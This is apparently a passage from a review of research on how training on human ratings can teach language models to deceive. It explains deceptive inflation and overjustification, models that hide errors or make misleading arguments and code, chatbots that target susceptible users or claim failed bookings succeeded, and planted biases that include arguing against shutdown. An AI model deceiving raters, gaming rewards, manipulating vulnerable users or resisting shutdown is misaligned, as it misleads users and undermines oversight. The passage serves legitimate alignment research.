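- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower true reward.

Hiding errors in the table is deceptive inflation, which raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent reward from 3.5 to 4.5. The probably futile installation is overjustification, which cuts the average underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true reward from 1 to −2.5. A doctoral student also overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

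The paper's main theorem concerns cases where RLHF's best policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best by RLHF's measure. In every such case, RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one identity:

apparent reward − true reward = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy RLHF selects has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side must therefore be larger too, which requires either more overestimation or less underestimation.

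The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that the rater assigns probabilities to what might have happened and votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the average reward under those probabilities. The probabilities can be badly wrong, but they must depend only on what the rater sees, not on which policy is in use. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons.

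This result classifies the ways RLHF can go wrong under partial observability, but it does not establish how often these failures occur. The worked examples support the argument more strongly, because they show that quite ordinary beliefs in a rater are enough to cause a failure.

The definitions also leave out intent. Deceptive inflation requires more overestimation and a higher apparent reward, but not that one caused the other. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a model's preference for a false statement is evidence of deceit only if the advantage of misleading someone contributes to that preference. Its example is a model that may have traded shares on inside information. Denying a real trade protects the model's gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains it nothing. A model that favours only the profitable falsehood gives better evidence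 of deceit than one that favours both.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the framework to AI agents and defines a policy's evaluation error as its apparent reward minus its true reward. By the identity above, overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, so the rater may be misinformed even when this error is zero.

### What a rater who knows the policy would believe

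The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who knows the policy in use would, on average, judge it correctly. If the rater knows that the assistant always hides errors, they can infer a failure from every silent log and correctly value hiding at 3. If they know that the assistant always stops after the driver, they can infer from the same log that it stopped and correctly value stopping at 1. No single interpretation of the silent log is right in both cases, and a labeller usually can't know which policy produced it, because training keeps changing the policy.

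In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result for a person and an assistant with the same goals. A person who knows the assistant's policy can hold well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant withholds information, because the person is less certain but isn't systematically misled.

They also prove that an assistant that fully shares the person's goals may sometimes have to withhold information to signal something only it knows, to find out what the person prefers, or to give an error-prone person an easier decision. A missing error message therefore doesn't prove that an assistant is putting its ratings ahead of the user.

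### Modelling what the rater can see

If developers knew how the rater interpreted each log, they could credit each vote to the events that the rater had in mind. Lang and colleagues tested this on four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. When they gave the learning system the rater's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three cases, although they attributed one of those successes to luck.

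The failure occurred in the CUDA example with even odds. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether the assistant was discarding errors or logging them openly, so the votes, however many there are, determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the votes perfectly, but so does a reward of 110 for success with errors hidden and −90 for success with open logging. A model trained on the second pair of rewards would hide its errors.

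The method works better when the assistant is installing NumPy, a Python library, and the default log reports only failures. The best policy is to install it with the default log, but ordinary RLHF never selects this, because skipping the installation always produces a log with no errors, while attempting it risks a visible failure. If the installation succeeds half the time, a rater who is more than 30% confident that a log with no errors means success rewards the assistant for skipping the job. A less trusting rater leads it to produce a long log that the rater doesn't want to read. Modelling the rater's beliefs correctly fixes both problems, because the true reward can then be worked out from the votes. In such cases, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward.

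Outside small examples, nobody can write down a labeller's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling beliefs about features instead, such as whether the robotic hand that misled its raters had grasped the object. If developers know that the raters believed it had, they can interpret the approval as approval of grasping. The approach also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't follow.

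To recover the rater's values completely, developers need observations that produce beliefs varied enough to separate the features from one another. They also need a list of those features, which no one has for a real person. Lang and Forré suggest adapting a large AI model whose internal representations are rich enough to express the person's features. Their work is theoretical, and they call this proposal preliminary.

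Another approach is to change the rater's behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that trained people to choose as the preference formula assumes, or reworded the question they answered. All the training methods improved the learned reward. Rewording could also help, but its effect depended on the task and the formula. Neither training nor rewording shows the rater events that the log leaves out.

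Sometimes developers can show the rater more of what the model did. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers a model that promises to read each file individually. It might do so, or it might process them all in one batch, and its text is the same either way. Nine raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which had happened. Nine is a small sample, but even a very careful reader could only guess from identical text. A record of the model's tool calls shows which one happened.

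Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing a few expensive, complete inspections with many cheap, partial ones, or letting raters question the model about what it did. Questioning helps only if developers can get the model to reveal what it knows, which is an unsolved problem.

### When the rater's preferences change

The rater in the software example is mistaken about what happened, but their wants stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose wants can also change. In this model, a person has a different reward function for each state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The model is broad enough to cover a labeller frightened by a threat.

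Their main example is Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. Bob initially rates this content −100, but he rates it +100 after seeing it. In the table, doing nothing is worth 0 and the system can act three times.

| Whose approval counts | Value of showing conspiracy content | Better choice |
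|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show it |
| Bob as he is at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 | Show it |
| Bob as he was at the start | 3 × (−100) = −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob at the current step, ignoring later ones | −100 at the first step | Do nothing |

All four are reasonable readings of "maximise Bob's approval", but they lead to opposite actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

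Relying on Bob's original preferences fails if he was already a conspiracy theorist when developers collected his ratings, even though it looks like the safest option. The system would then keep him one, and would try to persuade him again if he changed his mind. Relying on original preferences can also make someone miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

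Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to counting approval at the end, because labellers compare answers after reading them. If an answer persuades a labeller that antibiotics cure colds, the labeller then judges the answer while holding that belief. A single answer can have this effect, just as counting Bob's approval at the end favours conspiracy content even when the system acts only once.

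Planning over fewer steps removes some kinds of influence. If the system counts Bob's approval at each step, showing him conspiracy content gets the same total approval over two steps as not showing it, and more over three. A theorem in the paper generalises this to simple settings in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. But a short horizon favours clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

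Carroll and colleagues also propose a strict test, in which a policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. For Bob, only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as evidence that caution alone is not enough, and that developers must make assumptions about which changing preferences should count. The rewards in the table don't determine which ones should. The table could be identical if the system had shown Bob language lessons that he hated at first and later loved, but many people would approve of that result.

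### From an incentive to a trained model

All these results describe optimal policies. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, say that an objective creates an incentive for influence when every optimal policy under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they otherwise would have. The results don't show that training will find such a policy.

The models also leave out the KL penalty, which matters here as it did for bribes. Suppose the starting model hides errors in 1% of its attempts to install CUDA and logs them openly in the other 99%, and the reward model reproduces the one-point advantage in apparent reward that hiding gives. The optimal policy then hides errors in only about 7% of attempts when β = 0.5, but in more than 99% when β = 0.1.

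A model is also more likely to hide errors than to offer bribes during training, because ordinary scripts often discard error messages and a model trained on code will have seen many examples. This makes it more plausible that training would reinforce hiding errors, but only experiments that train models on human approval can show whether it does.

The software example may understate the problem. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened on the computer, not on what the assistant says about it. Their model therefore excludes an assistant that fails to install CUDA and then writes that the installation succeeded, although this would be the simplest way for a chatbot to deceive a rater.

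## Experiments that train models on human approval

Researchers have seen training on human ratings go wrong since at least 2017. The two earliest cases here are of historical interest, because the systems were simple and the people running them could see what had happened. Later researchers tested whether a trained model can fool people who are paid to catch its mistakes.

### The robot hand and the Reddit summaries

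In the first case, a simulated robot hand seemed to grasp an object while hovering in front of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the training method, an early form of RLHF in which people compared pairs of short video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that the hand fooled its evaluators because they had only one camera angle. Stricter instructions would probably not have helped. The contractors who compared clips for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper on the method, had to judge only events they saw. That rule is sensible, but it fails when the picture is misleading. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. It reported that this dealt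 with the problem, but gave no figures for how often the hand had fooled anyone.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using hired labellers' comparisons of nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries. When the training was done, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time over the ones Reddit users had written. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

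In the same project, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell as the KL penalty weakened. A reward model learns from the kind of text that labellers have compared, and its scores are unreliable for text that is very different. It gave the over-optimised summaries high scores, but the labellers disliked them, which showed the researchers that something was wrong.

In an earlier summarisation project, the model copied heavily from the source text. The labellers liked this, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and monitoring their labellers closely. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This remedy depends on researchers being able to recognise a good summary, so it is less useful for tasks that are hard for everyone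 to judge.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two hard tasks with known right answers.

The question-answering task used questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The programming task was to solve algorithmic problems in Python. Each problem had about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The starting models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

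The people who judged the outputs did not supply the training reward. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, both based on other people's ratings. They trained one on 8,525 ratings, made without a time limit, of arguments about this type of question. They trained the other on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models.

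The researchers had too few human ratings for programming, so they simulated the rater. A pilot study had found that people check a program by writing two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The simulated rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between human raters (0.63).

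People did all the final judging. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. None of them knew which version of the model had produced an output.

A question-answering evaluator earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The pay for programming depended on confidence as well:

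| Verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Someone guessing at random would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by saying they were unsure. The confidence ratings therefore mean little, and Wen and colleagues advise caution with them. But neither scheme rewarded anyone for approving an output they believed to be wrong, so the false approvals were probably honest mistakes.

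RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. It changed people's judgements a good deal:

| | Questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

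The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are for the same questions. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The first two rows also show which mistakes became more common, because an extra false approval raises both approval and wrong judgements, while an extra rejection of a correct output raises wrong judgements and lowers approval. If correctness stayed exactly the same, false approvals account for practically all of the new mistakes in programming (about 14 per 100 programs) and about 11 of the 16 new mistakes per 100 answers in the first column. The other 5 are correct answers that people now rejected.

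Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The programming evaluators didn't try less hard either, as they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsense, and an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more plausible and each argument defended the same answer throughout. In one case the model made up statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

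The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators could no longer find the bug by reading the code, so they relied on tests, which the programs passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's attempt at the same problem passed more of the official tests, 58.3%, but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

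The programming result is partly built into the reward, since a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. But the habit carried over to the evaluators' own tests, which were not used in training. The tangled code is harder to explain as a trick, because the simulated rater never read the code and did not reward confusing people. It was probably a side effect of training, but it still misled evaluators.

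To test whether the flawed rewards were to blame, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. People judged a random 160 of the original 250 items for each task. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval increased far less than before. The question-answering model had no incentive to explain itself well, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and many evaluators chose "unsure".

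This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A developer who compared the two training runs by human approval alone would have been inclined to keep the less accurate model.

Wen and colleagues' summary of the training data weakens the question-answering result, because it lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had to guess what the passage said and could improve its persuasiveness much more easily than its accuracy. However, they also describe the model quoting fragments of the passage, which it could hardly do without seeing it. The model also had some room to improve its accuracy, since the control run raised correctness.

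The time limits also matter. The evaluators had three minutes for 3,700 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. This resembles a rushed labelling job more than a careful one, and labellers with more time might catch more of the errors. Wen and colleagues also did not test more or less capable evaluators.

The researchers tested an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at identifying bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

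### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used only simulated users to rate the chatbot during training. Training a chatbot on the approval of real people with gambling problems, to see whether it starts to encourage their gambling, would be hard to justify.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of opening situations. A language model then played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both groups. They repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising.

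| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip or a table | Hearing no mention of an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The good experience that followed the risky choice | To leave out the risks |
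| Politics | Agreement | To agree more strongly, however extreme the view |

Like the program that hides its error messages, the booking assistant hid a failure from the person rating it. Its booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that. Claiming success earned the assistant a good rating because the user gave the rating before reaching the airport and could discover that they had no booking only later. One possible remedy is to ask for the rating after the trip.

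Before training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well, apart from some bad advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues relied on random variation among the chatbot's replies and did not search specifically for bad behaviour. They suggest that the method was good at picking up subtle changes that raised the reward. This is relevant to the argument that training can't reinforce what a model never does, because a chatbot can come to endorse theft gradually if each slightly more understanding reply scores better than the last.

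In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is implausible. The researchers therefore split the users into a group that rewarded such encouragement and a group that rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

The model could tell the two groups apart because each user came with a profile. Susceptible users' profiles listed traits such as being gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the others' profiles suggested an independent person. As noted earlier, targeting 2% of users requires a clue about 49 times as common among them as among the rest. These profiles easily meet that threshold because they make it nearly explicit which group the user belongs to.

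Further runs replaced this obvious clue, using an even mix of the two groups:

- When the only difference was a favourite colour, the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement and users who liked blue would not. It learned this faster than it had learned from the word "gullible", perhaps because that word prompts a safety-trained model to take extra care.
- When the researchers removed the profile and left only faint hints in the opening message, the chatbot struggled to separate the groups in one exchange but managed easily in two.
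- When the opening messages were identical, it had to learn from the conversation itself. It gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

The last figures would not carry over to a population in which only 2% of users are susceptible. At those rates, in every thousand users, the chatbot would give harmful replies to 15 of the 20 susceptible ones and to 196 of the other 980. Most of those replies would get bad ratings, so training would discourage them. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the ratio to depend on the mix of users. They showed that the chatbot could target a tiny minority when it had a strong clue, and that it could target users from weak clues when half of them were susceptible, but not that it could target a tiny minority from weak clues.

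Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often accepted deceiving users for their own good. This could reflect a strategy, or it could equally be a justification for behaviour that training had already instilled. They draw no firm conclusion because written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces the answer.

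### What filtering and safety training did

Mixing standard safety examples into every round of training hardly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved anyway, so a developer who trusted those tests would have thought the safety training had worked. The tests also failed to detect the behaviour of the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, which scored no worse on them than it had before training.

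Filtering worked better, though unevenly. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried four versions, none clearly the best: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still let most of these replies through. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that the filter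 had judged acceptable.

### What simulated users can show

Experiments with simulated users can show what a training method teaches a chatbot under a given pattern of ratings. If some users reward the chatbot for encouraging them to gamble, and it can recognise those users, an ordinary training method can teach it to encourage them. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small chatbot.

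The simulation can't show how many people would give such ratings, because the researchers instructed the simulator to produce them. They acknowledge that some of their choices are unrealistic, such as having users take up a risky habit and reliably enjoy it. A person pleased by the first encouraging reply might be alarmed by the fifth. In most of the conversations, the same Llama model played both the chatbot and the user who rated it, so the chatbot may have learned replies that please Llama in particular.

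Williams and colleagues answer that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. That seems a safe assumption for flattery and validation, but it is less safe for more extreme replies, such as one that advised a pharmacist with a gambling habit on selling medication from her workplace. They cite Wen and colleagues for evidence from real people, but those people were judging facts and code and had a financial incentive to be accurate.

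Paid labellers are also harder to target than users with profiles. Williams and colleagues note an exception for labellers who chat with the model before rating it, because the conversation gives the model information about them.

### Why threats and bribes had little chance to appear

Wen and colleagues describe models that use misleading arguments and write code that is hard to check. Williams and colleagues list sycophancy, lies and steering. Neither group lists threats or bribes, but neither experiment was a good test for them.

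A threat in a program's comments can't change the result of the two tests that decided its reward. The reward models for question answering were trained on pooled ratings, which would lower the score of a crude bribe if most raters disliked it. A simulated user could have responded to a promised gift, since a language model can play someone who wants money, but the chatbot would first have had to offer one by chance.

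Encouragement comes in degrees, which made it easy for training to shift the model gradually from kind replies to harmful ones. It is much less obvious what a slight bribe would look like, or why a rater would prefer a reply that contained one.

### A bias that comes with good answers

In the experiments so far, someone approved an output they should have rejected. Training can also spread an unwanted trait when every rater judges correctly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

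A comparison records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. The model in training writes the answers that labellers compare, so it determines which traits appear together in the data. Suppose it includes some odd feature only in its good answers. Labellers will prefer those answers, the reward model will learn to reward the feature as well as the quality, and training will produce more of both.

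For the feature, Hahm and colleagues used mentions of "AI", which are harmless and easy to count. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were accurate and kept mentioning "AI". The rest didn't mention it and were very poor, because the researchers had generated the examples of poor answers by asking for ones that told the user to do harmful things without warning.

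An AI grader, GPT-4.1, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the winner mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, while only the loser did in 0.12%. But between answers with otherwise similar content, the grader chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not prefer the word itself.

Hahm and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 20 people from the crowdwork site Prolific, who each judged 50 prompts. In 36% of cases, only the answer they judged best mentioned AI, and in 1.3%, only the answer they judged worst did. People therefore showed the same pattern as the AI grader, but the training used the AI grader's choices.

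Given two answers with similar content, the reward model scored the one that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time, with an average lead of 0.61 points. The share of the language model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% before RLHF to almost all of them after training with either reinforcement learning or DPO.

The KL penalty was too small to prevent this. Raising the share of answers that mention AI from 19% to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.194) ≈ 1.6. The researchers used a β of 0.001 for reinforcement learning, so the penalty was about 0.002 points. Even a β of 0.1 would have made it only 0.16, still well below the reward for mentioning AI. The penalty would be much larger for a bribe that starts in one in a billion answers than for a habit that already appears in a fifth of them.

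The same approach worked with less innocent features. Hahm and colleagues tied good answers to sexism, populism or militarism, to advertising for Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and to three kinds of self-serving behaviour, such as arguing against being switched off. For these features, they sampled up to 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, instead of retraining the model. All nine features became more common.

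They also varied how strongly the feature correlated with quality. When answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better, keeping the best of 16 answers raised their share from 11% to 33%. When answers with and without the mention were about equally good, the share didn't rise. The trigger phrase was unnecessary, since a model that linked quality to the word on all prompts went from 45% to 97%.

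Replacing the reward model did not help. Four publicly available reward models all gave lower scores to answers with the word when the content was otherwise similar, but they still selected answers that contained it because those answers were better. It is hard to call this an error, since the model writing the answers rarely produced a good one without the word.

The researchers also tried several defences during training:

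| Defence | Highest share of answers mentioning AI | How often the trained model beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages several reward models | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM, which adds pairs designed to break up accidental links | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM, which limits what the reward model can take from each answer | 59% | 64% |

Collecting new comparisons from the trained model and repeating the process suppressed the habit by the fifth round, because by then both answers in most pairs mentioned AI and the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. Quality also improved more slowly in that round. This trade-off may partly reflect the experiment's design, since the model seldom gave good answers without the word, which left any defence few such answers to use.

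A separate test checked for answers that fall into two clusters, one with much higher rewards. It detected the trigger phrase, but more than half of the prompts it flagged were false alarms.

Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models on the preference data to test whether it could spread the habit without a specially prepared model. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases were modest compared with the model they had built for the purpose, in which the habit became nearly universal.

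The lay summary of *Alignment Tampering* calls the flaw "not just theoretical" but doesn't mention that the researchers had trained the link between quality and bias into the model. In the paper, they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training, but they give some reasons to suspect it, including earlier work in which reward models trained for truthfulness also showed a political bias. An adversary who could tamper with the training data would not need the link to arise by accident. In one test, the bias grew once 5% of the comparisons favoured it.

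## Experiments on what sways human judges

Researchers have looked for weaknesses in human judgement that training could exploit. They showed people answers or arguments, or gave them small gifts, and recorded how their judgements changed. They did not use the results to train any model. Some of the tasks are almost identical to a labeller's work, while others, such as conversations about politics, are only loosely related to it.

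### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran the experiment most like a real labelling job. They hired native English speakers on Prolific and showed them pairs of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by chatbots. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A separate group checked the texts for particular kinds of error.

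In the main experiment, five models of the time wrote 1,500 answers under hidden instructions about style. One instruction told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
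|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the workers found the fewest. The workers reported 57% as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in assertive ones.

The right-hand column is weaker evidence. Its sample of 300 answers covered five styles, including simpler and more complex language, so each style had about 60 answers. The gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore a difference of seven or eight answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. But the workers' column is based on far more answers, and its pattern is the opposite of what an accurate checker would produce.

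Workers earned 60p for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer. The instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but workers had little time to do so. They may have relied on tone instead, because it is quicker to judge than accuracy.

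In an earlier round with 900 texts, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score more than any other fault, while factual errors and misreporting the source material mattered much less. Training on such scores would reward a model for guessing rather than refusing to answer. Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assured.

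Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But the obvious fault also lowered their ratings of other qualities, including factual accuracy, even though a true statement about gin is still true when the question is about bicycles.

People who first went through a checklist of specific errors gave overall scores that matched the errors slightly more closely than did the scores of people who hadn't seen it. The checklist can't do much about confident falsehoods, though, because the people who missed them in the table were using it.

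### Ratings of flattering advice

Unlike an assertive tone, which can accompany any answer, sycophancy changes what raters hear about themselves. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Hosking and colleagues cite the paper's finding that optimising a model for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy.

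Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how much sycophancy affects ratings of personal advice. In one experiment, 804 people each read about a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster, then read either GPT-4o's reply or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum. Each earned $2.50 for about 12 minutes.

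In the other experiment, the researchers paid 800 people $4 each to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They called it objective or fair about as often as the other chatbot, so many of them apparently didn't notice that it was flattering them.

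The 9% difference can be converted into the kind of comparison that RLHF uses. In the live experiment, the gap was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, and the published confidence interval implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points either side of the average. If a random person's rating of the sycophantic chatbot were compared with another person's rating of the critical one, the sycophantic chatbot would win about 59% of the time. That is close to the invented 60% preference for praise in the antibiotics example, where training with a low β made praise nearly universal. The conversion is rough because nobody in the experiment compared two conversations side by side.

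The design probably makes sycophancy look more valuable than it is in an ordinary comparison, because the alternative was a chatbot told to find fault. People may have marked that chatbot down as much as they marked the sycophantic one up. A reply that gently raised the other person's point of view might have narrowed the gap. The conflicts in the live experiment were also deliberately ambiguous, so a high rating for a supportive reply isn't necessarily mistaken. The Reddit experiment is better evidence on that point because it at least had a community verdict to go by.

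The Reddit experiment also bears on the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy is worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Participants rated replies to someone else's story and still preferred the flattering ones. However, they were told to imagine the story was their own, an instruction labellers don't usually get.

The *Science* version of this work, published under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also finds that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. If people reward approval this reliably, one would expect chatbots to give a lot of it, but the comparison can't separate the effect of ratings from the effect of the text the models first learned from.

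### Judges who are paid to be right

Nobody in those experiments lost money by rating badly. An employer might hope that a bonus for accuracy would make labellers harder to fool.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some questions tested general knowledge, some contained a trap (such as a choice between the real author of a book and a made-up one), and some asked for a forecast, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. One group of 180 worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic.

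For each question, the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human advisers also earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their adviser might be an AI and might give unhelpful input, but they couldn't look anything up.

| Adviser | Correct when the adviser argued for the truth | Correct when the adviser argued for a falsehood |
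|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

False arguments from Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as false arguments from a person. Since Claude argued for the truth about half the time, people paired with it averaged roughly 69% accuracy overall, slightly worse than people who had no help.

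In a follow-up, false arguments from DeepSeek v3 similarly reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. The follow-up had no new group of human advisers, so its comparison between the AI and people is weaker.

Paying these judges for accuracy clearly didn't make them immune to being swayed. It's unclear how much the payment helped, because the quiz had no unpaid group for comparison. The study by Wen and colleagues has the same limitation, since all its evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

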